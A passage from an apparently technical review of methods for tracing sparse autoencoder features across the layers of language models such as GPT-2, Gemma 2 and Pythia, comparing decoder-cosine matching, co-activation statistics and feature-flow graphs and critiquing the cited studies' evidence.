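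The comparison covers only one pair of layers, but Cao and colleagues found something similar in the tests that produced the SAE Match percentages above. When they matched layers directly, a language model judged more nearest-neighbour pairs "similar" in five of six comparisons. The lead was substantial for layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 (66.2% against 55.6%). The other four leads were each under four percentage points, or fewer than four of the 100 sampled pairs.

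Cao and colleagues found that matching distant layers directly by nearest neighbour did better than chaining matches between neighbouring layers in all four of their comparisons, though one difference was tiny. These results don't support the advice of Laptev and colleagues, who recommend chaining because they say meanings change too much between distant layers for direct matching.

### Writing in the same direction, or being read

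Decoder cosine measures whether two latents write in the same direction. A different product measures whether a later latent reads what an earlier one wrote. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used it to link the latents of transcoders. When earlier latent $i$ has activation $z_i$, its transcoder adds $z_i d_i$ to the residual stream, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction. A later latent $j$ computes its encoder value by taking the inner product of the stream with its encoder vector $e_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

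$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the text, but $d_i \cdot e_j$ is a fixed number computed from the weights. Routes through attention heads need a separate calculation.

Dunefsky and colleagues also used token embeddings in place of $d_i$ to see which tokens would directly activate a latent. For one latent in GPT-2's first MLP, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". Before anyone had looked at text that activates the latent, these tokens suggested that it responds to Polish and other European surnames.

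Two latents can have a high decoder–decoder product even when their decoder–encoder product is zero. Suppose two later latents have decoder directions 40° apart. The SAE might learn an encoder vector for the second latent that is perpendicular to the first one's decoder direction, so that the first feature doesn't activate the second latent. An earlier latent with the same decoder direction as the first then has a decoder cosine of 0.77 with the second, which is above the 0.7 cutoff, but contributes nothing to its activation.

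*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes an extreme case of the same problem. An SAE can learn the right decoder direction for a latent that almost never fires, because TopK selects other latents instead.

Two latents can have a decoder–encoder link without meaning the same thing. A latent for Polish surnames could help activate one for surnames in general, and a negative product means that one latent suppresses another. For two residual-stream SAEs, if the block between them did nothing, the full matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}$ would give the later encoder's response to the earlier reconstruction, apart from constant terms.

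*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) uses the product $E J D$ to include the block. $D$ is the earlier decoder, $E$ is the later encoder, and $J$ is the block's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how the block's output responds to small changes in its input. The strength of each edge depends on the text because $J$ does.

Even an accurate edge doesn't determine whether the later latent will fire, because a plain linear map leaves out the TopK step that selects the active latents. Li set one latent's activation to zero at layer 3 of Pythia-70M and used $E J D$ to predict how the activations at layer 4 would change. When the prediction kept the same set of active latents, its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying TopK again to the predicted encoder values reduced the error to 12%.

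To find out how many links decoder cosine misses, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, looked for cases in Pythia-160M where two latents together predict a third. The first was in the residual stream after layer 7, the second in the output of layer 8's MLP, and the third in the residual stream after layer 8. They removed the MLP latent's contribution and called the effect strong if the third latent's activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

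They found 38,125 strong effects among 262,735 candidates. In 88% of the strong effects, neither of the two earlier latents had a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more with the third, and in 62% neither reached 0.4. In a partial check on Gemma 3 4B, neither reached 0.7 in 54% of strong effects. But when the MLP latent and the third latent had a cosine of at least 0.7, 70% of the effects were strong, compared with 14.5% overall.

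However, the criterion for a strong effect may be too easy to meet. If the standard deviation covers all tokens, as the formula suggests, it is small for a latent that seldom fires. For a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, always with the same strength, two standard deviations are only about 6% of its activation when it fires. Some of the links that cosine similarity misses may therefore have only minor effects.

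### Fitting the map to data

Instead of computing $T$ from the weights, one could run the model on text and fit $T$ so that it predicts the later activations from the earlier ones:

$$\min_T \sum_{\text{tokens}} \lVert f^{(t+1)} - T f^{(t)} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j,i} |T_{ji}|$$

The second term pushes weak links to zero. A fitted map doesn't require a feature to keep its direction. It can also learn suitable weights for overlapping latents, so it would avoid the overshoot of the cosine-weighted maps.

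Estimating $T$ requires a lot of data, because it has as many entries as the table of inner products in SAE Match and many latents rarely fire. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire about 50 times in a sample of 500,000 tokens. Without the penalty, nearly every latent would have a small link to nearly every other. The number of links that remain with the penalty depends on $\lambda$, and so does the number of splits and merges.

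The edges also become harder to interpret. A fitted edge means that one latent's activity helps predict another's. A latent for mathematical notation could predict a later one for the word "theorem" just because both occur in the same documents. If two earlier latents always fire together, the fit doesn't determine which one should get the edge. A decoder cosine has a narrower meaning, but it doesn't depend on what occurs together in the sample.

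Few published papers seem to fit such a map between the SAEs of different layers. The closest example is Li's comparison of SAEs trained on the *same* layers of Pythia-70M with different random seeds. Li wrote each decoder direction of one SAE as a combination of a few directions from the other, with only positive coefficients, and did the same for the encoder vectors. This method needs only the SAEs' weights, not any text.

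Li tested the maps by using them to convert one seed's matrix $E J D$ into the other's. A perfect conversion would score 1, and one no better than a matrix of zeros would score 0. The sparse maps scored 0.57, while one-to-one matching scored 0.22. A single partner gave a satisfactory fit for only 20% of the decoder directions.

This is good evidence that allowing several partners preserves more information. But both SAEs described the same layers of the same network, so no feature could have split or merged between them, and all of the recombining came from the dictionaries. A fitted map between two different layers would presumably include similar recombinations, with nothing to distinguish them from real changes in the network.

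### Correcting for rotation before matching

A much smaller map can be fitted between the residual streams themselves:

$$x^{(t+1)} \approx A\,x^{(t)} + c$$

Gemma 2 2B's stream has 2,304 dimensions, so $A$ has 5.3 million entries, about a fiftieth as many as $T$. One can then compare $A a_i$, instead of $a_i$, with the later decoder directions. The constant $c$ drops out because a decoder direction describes a change in the stream, not a position.

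Applying the linear map $A$ helps if directions turn together. If a block turned every direction by 30°, each persisting feature's directions before and after the block would have a cosine of only 0.87, and applying $A$ would bring it back to 1. But a linear map can't turn each feature independently when there are seven times as many latents as dimensions. $A$ can also absorb some of the block's computation. If the block adds a "France" direction whenever "Paris" is present, the best $A$ may map "Paris" to a mixture of the "Paris" and "France" directions.

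The tuned lens, a tool for reading a model's provisional predictions at each layer, already provides maps of this form. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) trained an affine translator for each layer that converts the stream into the form used at the final layer, so that the model's output matrix can turn the result into next-token predictions. Passing the decoder directions of two layers through their translators would put both in final-layer coordinates.

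Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 66 million tokens in total. The loss measures only agreement with the model's final predictions, so training doesn't push a translator to preserve features that don't affect those predictions.

Belrose and colleagues found that a translator trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. This suggests that the coordinates change slowly from layer to layer and that correcting them matters more when the layers are far apart.

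In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) tested tuned-lens translators on a single SAE trained on every layer at once, applying them before the encoder and reversing them after the decoder. If rotation were the main reason that latents seem confined to one layer, this should have made the latents active at more layers. Reconstruction error fell in all three models tested, but the latents were not obviously active at more layers, so the kind of rotation that a tuned lens corrects doesn't seem to be the main reason.

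A translator that can only rescale and shift each coordinate needs less data than a more general map, but it can't correct a rotation. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) fits such translators from roughly 8,000 examples per layer, and it also finds that the stream gradually rotates with depth.

Affine maps can also make some of the matching unnecessary. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps between selected layers on 500,000 tokens, subtracted each map's prediction from the later layer's activations, and trained an SAE on the remainder. This removes much of what a later SAE would otherwise have to relearn. Replacing the activations at several layers of Gemma 2 9B with these SAEs' reconstructions raised the model's loss about half as much as using ordinary SAEs did.

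But "new" then means "not linearly predictable from the earlier layer", which isn't quite the same as "first computed here". A feature that a block computes for the first time will be missing from the remainder if it is easy to predict from the earlier layer. Poduval and colleagues also note that storing a full matrix for every pair of layers could take a lot of space in wider models.

Every layer processes the same tokens, so Cao and colleagues can match latents without learning a map between layers. They represent a latent by the tokens that activate it most strongly, then take the later layer's activations at those tokens, using whichever activations the later SAE was trained on, such as the residual stream. The earlier latent and each candidate match are then sets of points in the same space, and the method picks the candidate whose points are closest to the earlier latent's.

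On neighbouring layers of GPT-2, this method was barely better than decoder cosine, with 68.2% of pairs judged "similar" against 66.2%. The difference was much larger on the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, at 58.6% against 20.4%. But the judge worked from captions based on activating tokens, which favours a method that also selects matches by those tokens.

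## How are latents matched by when they fire?

To match latents by when they fire, researchers run text through the model and record the tokens on which each latent is active, since the weights of two SAEs don't show which latents fire together on real text. Two latents at neighbouring layers that fire on the same tokens probably represent the same feature, even if its direction has changed between the layers. Balcells and colleagues compared latents this way across a whole model in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*.

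### Ten million tokens through GPT-2 small

The researchers used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. An SAE with 24,576 latents reads the residual stream just before each block, for about 300,000 latents in total. They compared every latent with every latent at the next layer, which gives $11 \times 24{,}576^2$ possible edges, or more than 6 billion.

They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model. Saving every activation would have required storing 3 trillion numbers, so they processed 4,096 tokens at a time and kept only running totals for each pair of latents, such as how often both fired. From these totals they computed four measures of similarity.

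Three of the measures depend only on whether a latent is active. Some latents fire far more strongly than others, so a single cutoff might count one as almost always active and another as never active. Balcells and colleagues therefore counted a latent as active when its activation reached 20% of its own maximum. Let $n_u$ be the number of tokens on which the earlier (upstream) latent is active, $n_d$ the number for the later (downstream) latent, and $n_{ud}$ the number on which both are active.

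| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | $n_{ud}/n_d$ | How often the earlier latent fires when the later one does |
| Sufficiency | $n_{ud}/n_u$ | How often the later latent fires when the earlier one does |
| Jaccard similarity | $n_{ud}/(n_u + n_d - n_{ud})$ | How often both fire when at least one does |

The fourth measure, Pearson correlation, also uses the strength of each activation. If the two latents have activations $u_t$ and $d_t$ on token $t$, with averages $\bar u$ and $\bar d$, it is

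$$r = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(d_t - \bar d)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (d_t - \bar d)^2}}$$

Suppose the earlier latent fires on 100 tokens, the later one on 40, and both on 38. Necessity is 38/40 = 0.95, sufficiency is 38/100 = 0.38, and Jaccard similarity is 38/102 = 0.37. The earlier latent fires on almost every token the later one does, but also on 62 others. We'd expect this combination of high necessity and low sufficiency when a general latent becomes specialised. We'd expect the reverse, low necessity and high sufficiency, when a specific latent feeds into a more general one.

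Pearson correlation falls quickly when one latent is broader than the other, and it doesn't show which one is broader. For rare latents that are either on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of necessity times sufficiency, which is 0.60 in this example. Even if all 40 of the later latent's tokens were among the earlier one's 100, it would be only 0.63.

### More than half of latents come or go at each layer

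Balcells and colleagues counted a latent as passing through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80% late in the network. The researchers suggest that early layers may build up features for later use, after which the model drops them from the stream.

One latent that does pass through responds to the word "panic". It has a counterpart at each of layers 0 to 5, and each correlates with the next at between 0.96 and 0.99. Small differences can add up along such a chain, so these correlations only guarantee that the latents at layers 0 and 5 correlate at 0.64 or more, although the true figure is probably much higher.

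The strict cutoff partly explains the large share of appearances and disappearances. Two on-or-off latents can reach a correlation of 0.95 only if the rarer one fires at least 90% as often as the other. If a latent split evenly into two more specific ones, each would correlate with it at no more than about 0.71. The count would then include one disappearance and two appearances, even though the model still represented everything the first latent did. Counts from other studies also differ, partly because of the dictionaries they use.

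The researchers chose the 0.95 cutoff by a kind of binary search. Starting near 0.5, they looked at random pairs of latents with descriptions written by GPT-3.5, judged whether the two meant the same thing, and moved the cutoff up or down accordingly. One pair with a correlation of 0.82, for instance, had the descriptions "long number sequences" and "phone numbers". Some of the descriptions were wrong, which can make two equivalent latents look different and would tend to push the cutoff too high.

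### Latents that look like AND and OR

Necessity and sufficiency can also describe how a later latent relates to several earlier ones. If two earlier latents each have a necessity of 0.99 for the same later latent, both must be active at least 98% of the time when it fires, which resembles an AND gate. If each has high sufficiency instead, the later latent almost always fires when either one does, which resembles an OR gate.

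Balcells and colleagues searched for later latents with exactly two such neighbours, using a cutoff of 0.999. These are two of their examples, with the automatic descriptions shortened:

| Pattern | Earlier latents | Later latent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia | Estonia |
| OR | Organisations with "Life" in their name; MetLife Stadium and Half-Life | The term "Life" |

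The "Life" example is probably simpler than its descriptions suggest. Its two earlier latents are at layer 0, where the SAE reads the stream before any block has run. At that point the stream contains only the token and its position, so a latent can't recognise the name of a stadium. More likely, one latent responds to "Life" with a space before it and the other to "Life" without one, which GPT-2 treats as different tokens. The OR would then combine two ways of writing the same word.

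An AND also requires more than high necessity, which shows that both earlier latents fire when the later one does, but not that the later one fires whenever both earlier ones do. Suppose two near-duplicate latents respond to all Baltic countries, and a later one responds only to Estonia. Both earlier latents have a necessity of 1, but the later latent is just more specific and doesn't combine them. Similarly, high sufficiency isn't enough for an OR, because the later latent may also fire on many tokens where neither earlier one does.

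Droste and colleagues used a score that would separate these cases. For earlier latents $s$ and $u$ and a later latent with activation $z$, it is

$$\frac{E[z \mid s,u] - E[z \mid s] - E[z \mid u] + E[z]}{\mathrm{std}(z)}$$

where, for example, $E[z \mid s]$ is the average of $z$ over tokens on which $s$ is active. If $s$ and $u$ are rare and independent, and $z$ is either 0 or 1, the numerator is close to 1 for an AND and close to −1 for an OR. For the two near-duplicate Baltic latents it is negative, so they would no longer look like an AND.

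The drawback is the number of combinations. For one layer of Pythia-160M, Droste and colleagues collected 199 million candidate triples from 20 million tokens, even though they considered only the strongest combinations on each token. They filtered these down to 262,735, which they tested.

### Groups that span several layers

To find larger patterns, Balcells and colleagues divided their graph into communities, which are groups of latents with many strong links to each other and few to the rest. One of the methods they used, the Leiden algorithm, moves latents between groups to increase modularity, the amount by which links within groups exceed what random linking would produce. It then treats each group as a single node and repeats the process.

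Many communities were chains with one latent per layer. Others contained several latents from the same layer that fired on tokens with similar meanings. In the communities the paper illustrates, latents from the same layer had decoder directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. The algorithm didn't use decoder directions, so this is independent evidence that the communities are meaningful.

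In one community, a latent at layer 2 responds to the word "evidence" in court cases, in scientific data and in discussions of the causes of economic events. A latent at layer 4 responds only to evidence in court. *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass*, by the same team writing as bensenberner, danibalcells and colleagues (2024), describes the later latents as covering mutually exclusive contexts. Another community shows a similar change for "special". A latent at layer 5 detects the word in several contexts, and one at layer 7 focuses on its use in the title of a law enforcement official.

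These links came from the necessity measure, which suits this kind of specialisation. With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, the general "evidence" latent would probably have counted as disappearing. The researchers have no theory of how the specialisation happens, and the pattern alone doesn't show whether the model or the SAEs produced it.

Communities don't always correspond to a single concept. One community of 24 latents covered both the names "Allen" and "Adams". The communities also depend on choices such as the similarity measure, the minimum edge strength, and whether stronger edges count for more.

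In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built similar groups in Gemma 2 2B from individual prompts. They took the five strongest latents on each token at every layer and linked latents at neighbouring layers whose activations correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They then removed latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, because these tend to be too general to interpret. For a question about the capital of China, this gave separate groups for the country and the idea of a capital city.

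A correlation within one prompt is much weaker evidence that two latents represent the same feature than a correlation across 10 million tokens. If two latents fire only on the word "China" in a prompt of a few dozen tokens, they correlate almost perfectly, even if one responds to China and the other to Asian countries in general. Grouping latents by such correlations shows which ones respond to the same part of a prompt, but not whether they represent the same feature. This mattered less to Deng and colleagues, who mainly wanted groups they could use to change the model's answers.

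### Did the next SAE simply miss the feature?

When a latent has no counterpart at the next layer, the feature may be gone, or it may still be in the stream without a latent to represent it. In the second case, the next SAE can't rebuild it, so the feature should show up in the reconstruction error:

$$\varepsilon = x' - \hat{x}'$$

Here $x'$ is the residual stream at the next layer and $\hat{x}'$ is the next SAE's reconstruction of it. Balcells and colleagues took tokens on which a vanished latent had been active and measured $\varepsilon \cdot d_i$, the component of $\varepsilon$ along that latent's old decoder direction $d_i$. If the feature were still present but had no latent, $\varepsilon \cdot d_i$ should rise with the latent's activation at the earlier layer.

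They found no evidence that it did, and concluded that these features probably no longer exist at the next layer, perhaps because the features split or merged with others.

The result is good evidence that the missing features aren't left over in the error along their old directions. But it doesn't rule out that a feature changed direction, or that the next SAE is rebuilding it from other latents, which would also leave nothing in the error.

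The second explanation is especially plausible because the test counted a latent as vanished if its necessity was below 0.4 for every latent at the next layer. Suppose a general "Life" latent at the next layer fires on 100 tokens, and an earlier latent for "Life" without a space fires on 30 of them. The earlier latent's necessity is 0.3, so it could count as vanished even though the general latent fires every time it does. The general latent could then account for much of the earlier latent's direction, leaving little of it in the error. A latent that splits into more specific ones wouldn't enter the test, because its necessity for each of them would be close to 1.

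A different check could detect some of these cases. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) studied image models, using a separate SAE for each layer and stage of training. They compared latents by Spearman correlation, which uses the rank order of activations instead of their size. To decide whether a latent was also present at another layer, they took the higher of two scores. The first was the latent's highest correlation with any latent in the other layer's SAE. For the second, they applied the latent's original SAE to the other layer's activations and measured how closely the latent's activation pattern matched the original.

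If the original SAE still works at the next layer, the feature is probably still there, even if the next SAE has merged it with something else. If it doesn't, the feature may have disappeared, but Järve and colleagues note that it may instead have rotated or split.

### Using matches to find wrong labels

Two latents that fire on almost exactly the same tokens should have the same description. When their automatic descriptions disagree, at least one is probably wrong or misleading. Balcells and colleagues used this to find mistakes in the descriptions from GPT-3.5, then checked the tokens on which the latents fired most strongly:

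| Description of the earlier latent | What it responds to | Description of its match | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding or cushioning | "pad" and "pads" | Objects with flat surfaces | 0.991 |
| A geographical location | "ria" | The term "ria" | 0.992 |
| Names followed by a country or position | "aur" | The word "aur" | 0.998 |

Longer chains make errors easier to notice. The descriptions in the "panic" chain include "a sense of urgency or crisis" and "feelings of intense fear or alarm", but three of the six mention panic itself. Someone who saw only one of the other descriptions might think the latent detected an emotion.

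Wrong descriptions also weaken the tests of SAE Match, whose judge received only descriptions like these. Such mistakes aren't limited to GPT-2. Deng and colleagues found that none of their groups for prompts about Spain had a description mentioning Spain, and that some groups for the word "beautiful" included latents described as being about Scotland.

### What firing patterns add, and what they cost

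Matching by activations needs enough text for both latents to fire many times, whereas the SAE Match method of Balagansky and colleagues needs only the weights of the two SAEs. Enough text is hard to collect when most latents fire rarely. For layers 4 and 5 of GPT-2 small, Balcells and colleagues found that at least 96% of pairs fired together 10 times or fewer in 2 million tokens. With 10 million tokens, the share was still 86%. Most of these pairs are presumably unrelated, but some could be a rare latent and its true counterpart.

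The researchers repeated the calculation with 100 million tokens and found that the correlations changed by only 0.00019 on average, which they took as a sign that 10 million was enough. But almost all the correlations are close to zero, so the average could stay this small even if the few that matter changed a lot. A change of 0.19 in one of every thousand correlations would give the same average. Between two layers, that would affect about 600,000 pairs of latents, roughly 25 times the number of latents in one SAE.

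Latents with few activations can also match by chance. If a latent fires on only three tokens, any other latent that happens to fire on the same three gets a perfect matching score. Balcells and colleagues warn that correlations based on fewer than about 10 shared activations may be spurious.

Even with more data, features that always occur together still look the same, and necessity favours earlier latents that fire often. If an earlier latent is active on 30% of all tokens, its necessity for an unrelated later latent will be about 0.3.

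*Features have life history. And we should care*, which uses a measure equivalent to necessity to link latents across layers, includes two safeguards against this. Links must have a lift above 2, meaning that the latents fire together more than twice as often as chance would predict. They must also reappear in at least 80% of random resamples of the data. (The printed formula for lift divides by the later latent's frequency once too often. If the researchers used it as written, many chance pairs would pass.)

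Comparing decoder weights avoids these sampling problems, but Balcells and colleagues found decoder cosine similarity less useful on its own. They say this is because the organisation of the residual stream may change with depth and because the weights don't reflect what happens on actual text. They dropped the measure after early results they call "not promising" and published no comparison.

Laptev and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view, preferring cosine similarity because activation statistics require so much data. They tested whether cosine similarity reflected firing in Gemma 2 2B. Similarity scores usually differed clearly depending on whether a latent's closest predecessor was active at the same time, so they consider cosine similarity a good proxy. The two teams used different models and SAEs, and neither measured which method finds more correct matches, so their results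 don't settle which method is better.

Matching by firing and matching by decoder direction partly agree. In Pythia-410M, the links in *Features have life history* had a median decoder cosine of 0.43, several times higher than for unlinked latents from the same layers. A cosine search with the common cutoff of 0.7 would still miss many of these links. Their cosines are low partly because they join broad latents to narrower ones at least six layers away, where we wouldn't expect identical directions. The evidence that any of these methods finds causal relationships is weaker. In GPT-2 small, ablating a latent tended to affect its match more when the two were more highly correlated, but the relationship was loose.

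### One-to-one matching by correlation

Correlations can also replace decoder similarities in SAE Match's assignment problem. *Features have life history* does this to follow latents through training. It trains separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, then matches latents one-to-one between successive checkpoints to maximize the total correlation. It discards every pair with a correlation below 0.5, which leaves latents without a good partner unmatched.

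*Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026) shows why activations can be the better choice for this purpose. Yang followed SAEs for one layer of Pythia-160M through training and matched their latents one to one. Matched decoder directions barely moved, with a cosine similarity of 0.895 between the random starting weights and the finished SAE. But in an SAE with TopK activation, the similarity of matched firing patterns to the finished version rose from 0.13 to 1 during training, as the latents learned to fire on very different tokens.

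Decoder directions may be more informative between layers. The SAEs for different layers are initialized separately, so their directions can't be similar just because both stayed close to a shared starting point.

One-to-one matching by correlation also leaves out most rare latents if the sample is small. *Features have life history* used 20,000 token positions and considered only latents active on at least 100 of them (0.5%). At the end of training, fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 49,000 latents at each layer of Pythia-160M met this threshold.

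## How is a feature-flow graph built, and what does one show?

A match between neighbouring layers covers one step of a feature's path through the model. A flow graph joins many such matches, with latents as nodes and matches as edges. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky, Aksenov and Gavrilov built flow graphs for Gemma 2 2B by matching latents to their nearest neighbours by decoder cosine similarity. They compared each latent with latents from the attention output, the MLP output and the earlier residual stream, so a graph can also suggest which part of a block produced a feature.

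### Three scores and four origins

The residual stream after layer $L$ is the sum of the stream after layer $L-1$, the attention output and the MLP output. Laptev and colleagues used a separate SAE for each of these. For a latent in the stream after layer $L$, with a decoder direction $f$ of length one, they computed three scores:

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; f \cdot d_k^{(P)}, \qquad P \in \{R, A, M\}$$

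Here $d_k^{(P)}$ is the decoder direction of latent $k$ in the SAE for the previous residual stream ($R$), the attention output ($A$) or the MLP output ($M$). Each score is the cosine between the latent and its nearest neighbour in that SAE, and this neighbour becomes its predecessor there. The scores sort latents into four classes:

| Score with the previous stream | Scores with attention and MLP | Origin | Likely meaning |
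|---|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Carried over | The feature passed through the block |
| High | At least one high | Processed | The block wrote to a feature that was already there |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn | The block created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained | No single earlier latent resembles it |

The boundary between high and low similarity differs from layer to layer. The closest of 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with $f$. Real decoder directions aren't random, so unrelated latents can score higher.

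The scores detect only additions. To remove a feature, an MLP has to write in the opposite direction, which gives a cosine near −1, and taking the maximum discards that value. "Processed" can mean either that a block strengthened an existing feature or that it added something new to it.

Laptev and colleagues match backward to find out where a latent came from. Backward matching gives every later latent a score, so a new one stands out by its low $s^{(R)}$. Forward matching starts from the earlier latents, so a new latent would show up only indirectly, as one that isn't the best match for any of them. Comparing against several SAEs also reveals a limited kind of merge, in which a latent from the stream and another from the MLP are both predecessors of the same later latent. Backward matching within one dictionary can't show this.

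### From single steps to a graph

The procedure repeats from the residual predecessor, which gets three scores of its own, and continues back to layer 0. It can also run forward from the starting latent to the last layer. This gives a chain with one residual latent per layer, with attention and MLP latents attached as side branches. The procedure doesn't trace the side branches further, so a graph can show that an MLP wrote a direction but not what caused the MLP to write it.

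Thresholds remove weak edges. For their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the chain wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5. They also dropped attention and MLP latents that scored below 0.15, a lenient cutoff, less than twice the value for random directions.

In Cao and colleagues' tests, matching distant layers directly worked better than chaining short steps between them. But a flow graph is meant to show what happens to a feature in the layers between, and a direct match from layer 24 to layer 7 skips those layers.

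Matching errors also build up along a flow graph. If each step is 90% accurate and errors are independent, a ten-step path is entirely correct about 35% of the time, and the 24-step path from layer 24 to layer 0 about 8% of the time. Each step would need to be 97% accurate for the 24-step path to have an even chance of being entirely correct.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Most probably occur at weak matches, so a path made only of strong ones should do better than these figures. A path can also recover from a wrong match, because the wrong latent and the right one may share a predecessor. But if many late latents lead back to the same few early ones, those early latents reveal little about any particular late one.

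### The particle-physics graph

The main example of Laptev and colleagues starts from latent 14548 at layer 24, which responds to particle physics according to its label on Neuronpedia. The graph contains 26 residual latents, one per layer, and nine MLP latents that passed a cutoff of 0.25. These are some of the residual latents, with their labels shortened:

| Layer | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neglect or care in families |
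| 2 | Numerical data from surveys and observations |
| 4 | Particle physics |
| 5 | Mathematical notation or scientific data |
| 6 | Dark Matter detection |
| 7 | Particle physics measurements |
| 11 | Particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
| 16 | Particle physics experiments |
| 17 | Gauge bosons and their interactions |
| 19 | Particle physics measurements and results |
| 24 | Particle physics and the Standard Model |

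At layer 7, the residual latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its predecessor, the Dark Matter latent, but 0.82 with an MLP latent labelled as datasets and classification. After that, the residual similarities are high and the MLP similarities low until layer 17, where the residual similarity is 0.48 and the similarity with an MLP latent for gauge theories (theories of the forces between particles) is 0.79.

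Laptev and colleagues interpret this as one feature that two MLPs modify. In their account, the path begins with science and experiments, the MLP at layer 7 adds measurement and data, and the MLP at layer 17 shifts the feature towards theory. They classify the latents at layers 7 and 17 as processed.

The scores fit "newborn" at least as well. If a high score had to exceed 0.5, the cutoff used to cut chains for steering, both latents would be newborn. The squared cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along another. For the layer-7 direction, that share is 9% for the Dark Matter latent and 67% for the MLP latent. At layer 17, it is 23% for the residual predecessor and 62% for the MLP latent. The steering cutoff would also have ended the backward path at layer 17 or later, removing everything before that point from the graph.

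The account also depends heavily on automatic labels. The labels for layers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 don't mention particle physics. W and Z bosons are gauge bosons, so if the label at layer 11 is right, the model already represented this subject six layers before the supposed shift towards it. Measurements appear again in the labels at layers 19 and 25, although theory should have replaced them after layer 17. At layer 7, two latents write in similar directions but have quite different labels, which suggests that at least one label is imprecise.

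The labels of matched latents are more similar when the match is strong. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these labels using a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, the average similarity was 0.61 for pairs with very similar decoder directions and 0.32 for weakly matched pairs. In GPT-2 small, it was 0.68 and 0.16.

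However, most of the strong pairs in GPT-2 were latents for single names, such as "Cruz" or "Matt", which are easy to label. A flow graph's labels are therefore most trustworthy where a feature hardly changes. If the labels differ across a weak match, such as the one at layer 7, the feature may have changed, or the match or one of the labels may be wrong.

### The London latent and its fashion-related ancestors

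Laptev and colleagues also used a flow graph to explain an odd result from steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had steered Gemma towards a layer-12 latent for mentions of London. The model wrote mostly ordinary sentences about London at the best steering strength, but at 1.6 times that strength it wrote about fashion, designers and art exhibitions.

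In the flow graph of the London latent, the labels in the first half of the model concern fashion, and those at layers 17 and 18 concern conferences. Laptev and colleagues suggest that the latent still contains the meaning of its ancestors, and that the whole graph might represent fashion and design exhibitions in London.

One plausible explanation is that the London direction overlaps slightly with a fashion direction. Gentle steering would then add too little fashion to matter, while strong steering would add enough to dominate the text. But the experiment steered with a vector designed to activate the London latent, not with the latent's decoder direction, so the fashion component may have come from elsewhere in that vector. The model may also associate London with fashion and galleries. Even at the best steering strength, one of the four sample texts in the steering paper mentioned the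 National Portrait Gallery, and another was about fashion in New York.

The explanation also came after the result. Laptev and colleagues explain a wedding latent similarly. Its early ancestors have labels about official meetings and agreements, and they suggest that these ancestors explain why steering with the latent produces words about ceremonies. With a dozen or more ancestors to choose from, it is easy to find one that fits. A better test would be to predict the side effects of steering from the graphs of many latents before doing any steering. Comparing the London latent's direction with those of the fashion latents in layer 12's own dictionary would also help, and it requires no chain.

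### Where active latents come from at each depth

To see how common each origin is, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on general web text, simple children's stories, mathematical text and Python code. They took 250 samples from each dataset and picked five random tokens from each sample. For every residual latent active on these tokens, they checked which of its three predecessors were also active.

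This method classifies latents by which of their predecessors are active instead of by cosine similarity. Each of the three predecessors may be active or inactive, which gives eight groups. A latent is "From RES" if only its residual-stream predecessor is active, "From MLP" if only its MLP predecessor is, "From RES & MLP" if only those two are, and "From nowhere" if none of the three is.

"From nowhere" was the largest group. Laptev and colleagues suggest that some latents may fire sporadically, or that some matches may be wrong. A lack of similar directions can't explain much of the group beyond the first few layers. Cho and colleagues measured the share of latents in Gemma 2 2B that had no match at the next layer, counting even a loose similarity (a cosine of at least 0.3) as a match. The share was 82.8% between layers 0 and 1 and 51.9% between layers 1 and 2, but under 5% later. Latents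 with similar directions don't necessarily fire on the same tokens, though.

The distribution of the groups changed with depth:

| Layers | Pattern in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | Unsettled, with many latents "From nowhere" or "From RES" |
| 6–15 | Fairly stable |
| 16–25 | "From RES" rises, while "From MLP" peaks around layer 18 and then falls |

Laptev and colleagues conclude that later layers create fewer new features and mostly carry existing ones forward. Balcells and colleagues found nearly the reverse in GPT-2 small, but they used a much stricter criterion for persistence. Laptev and colleagues count a latent as "From RES" if its nearest residual neighbour fires at all on that token and the other two predecessors don't. A feature that gradually becomes more specific could count as new by the stricter criterion and as carried over by the looser one.

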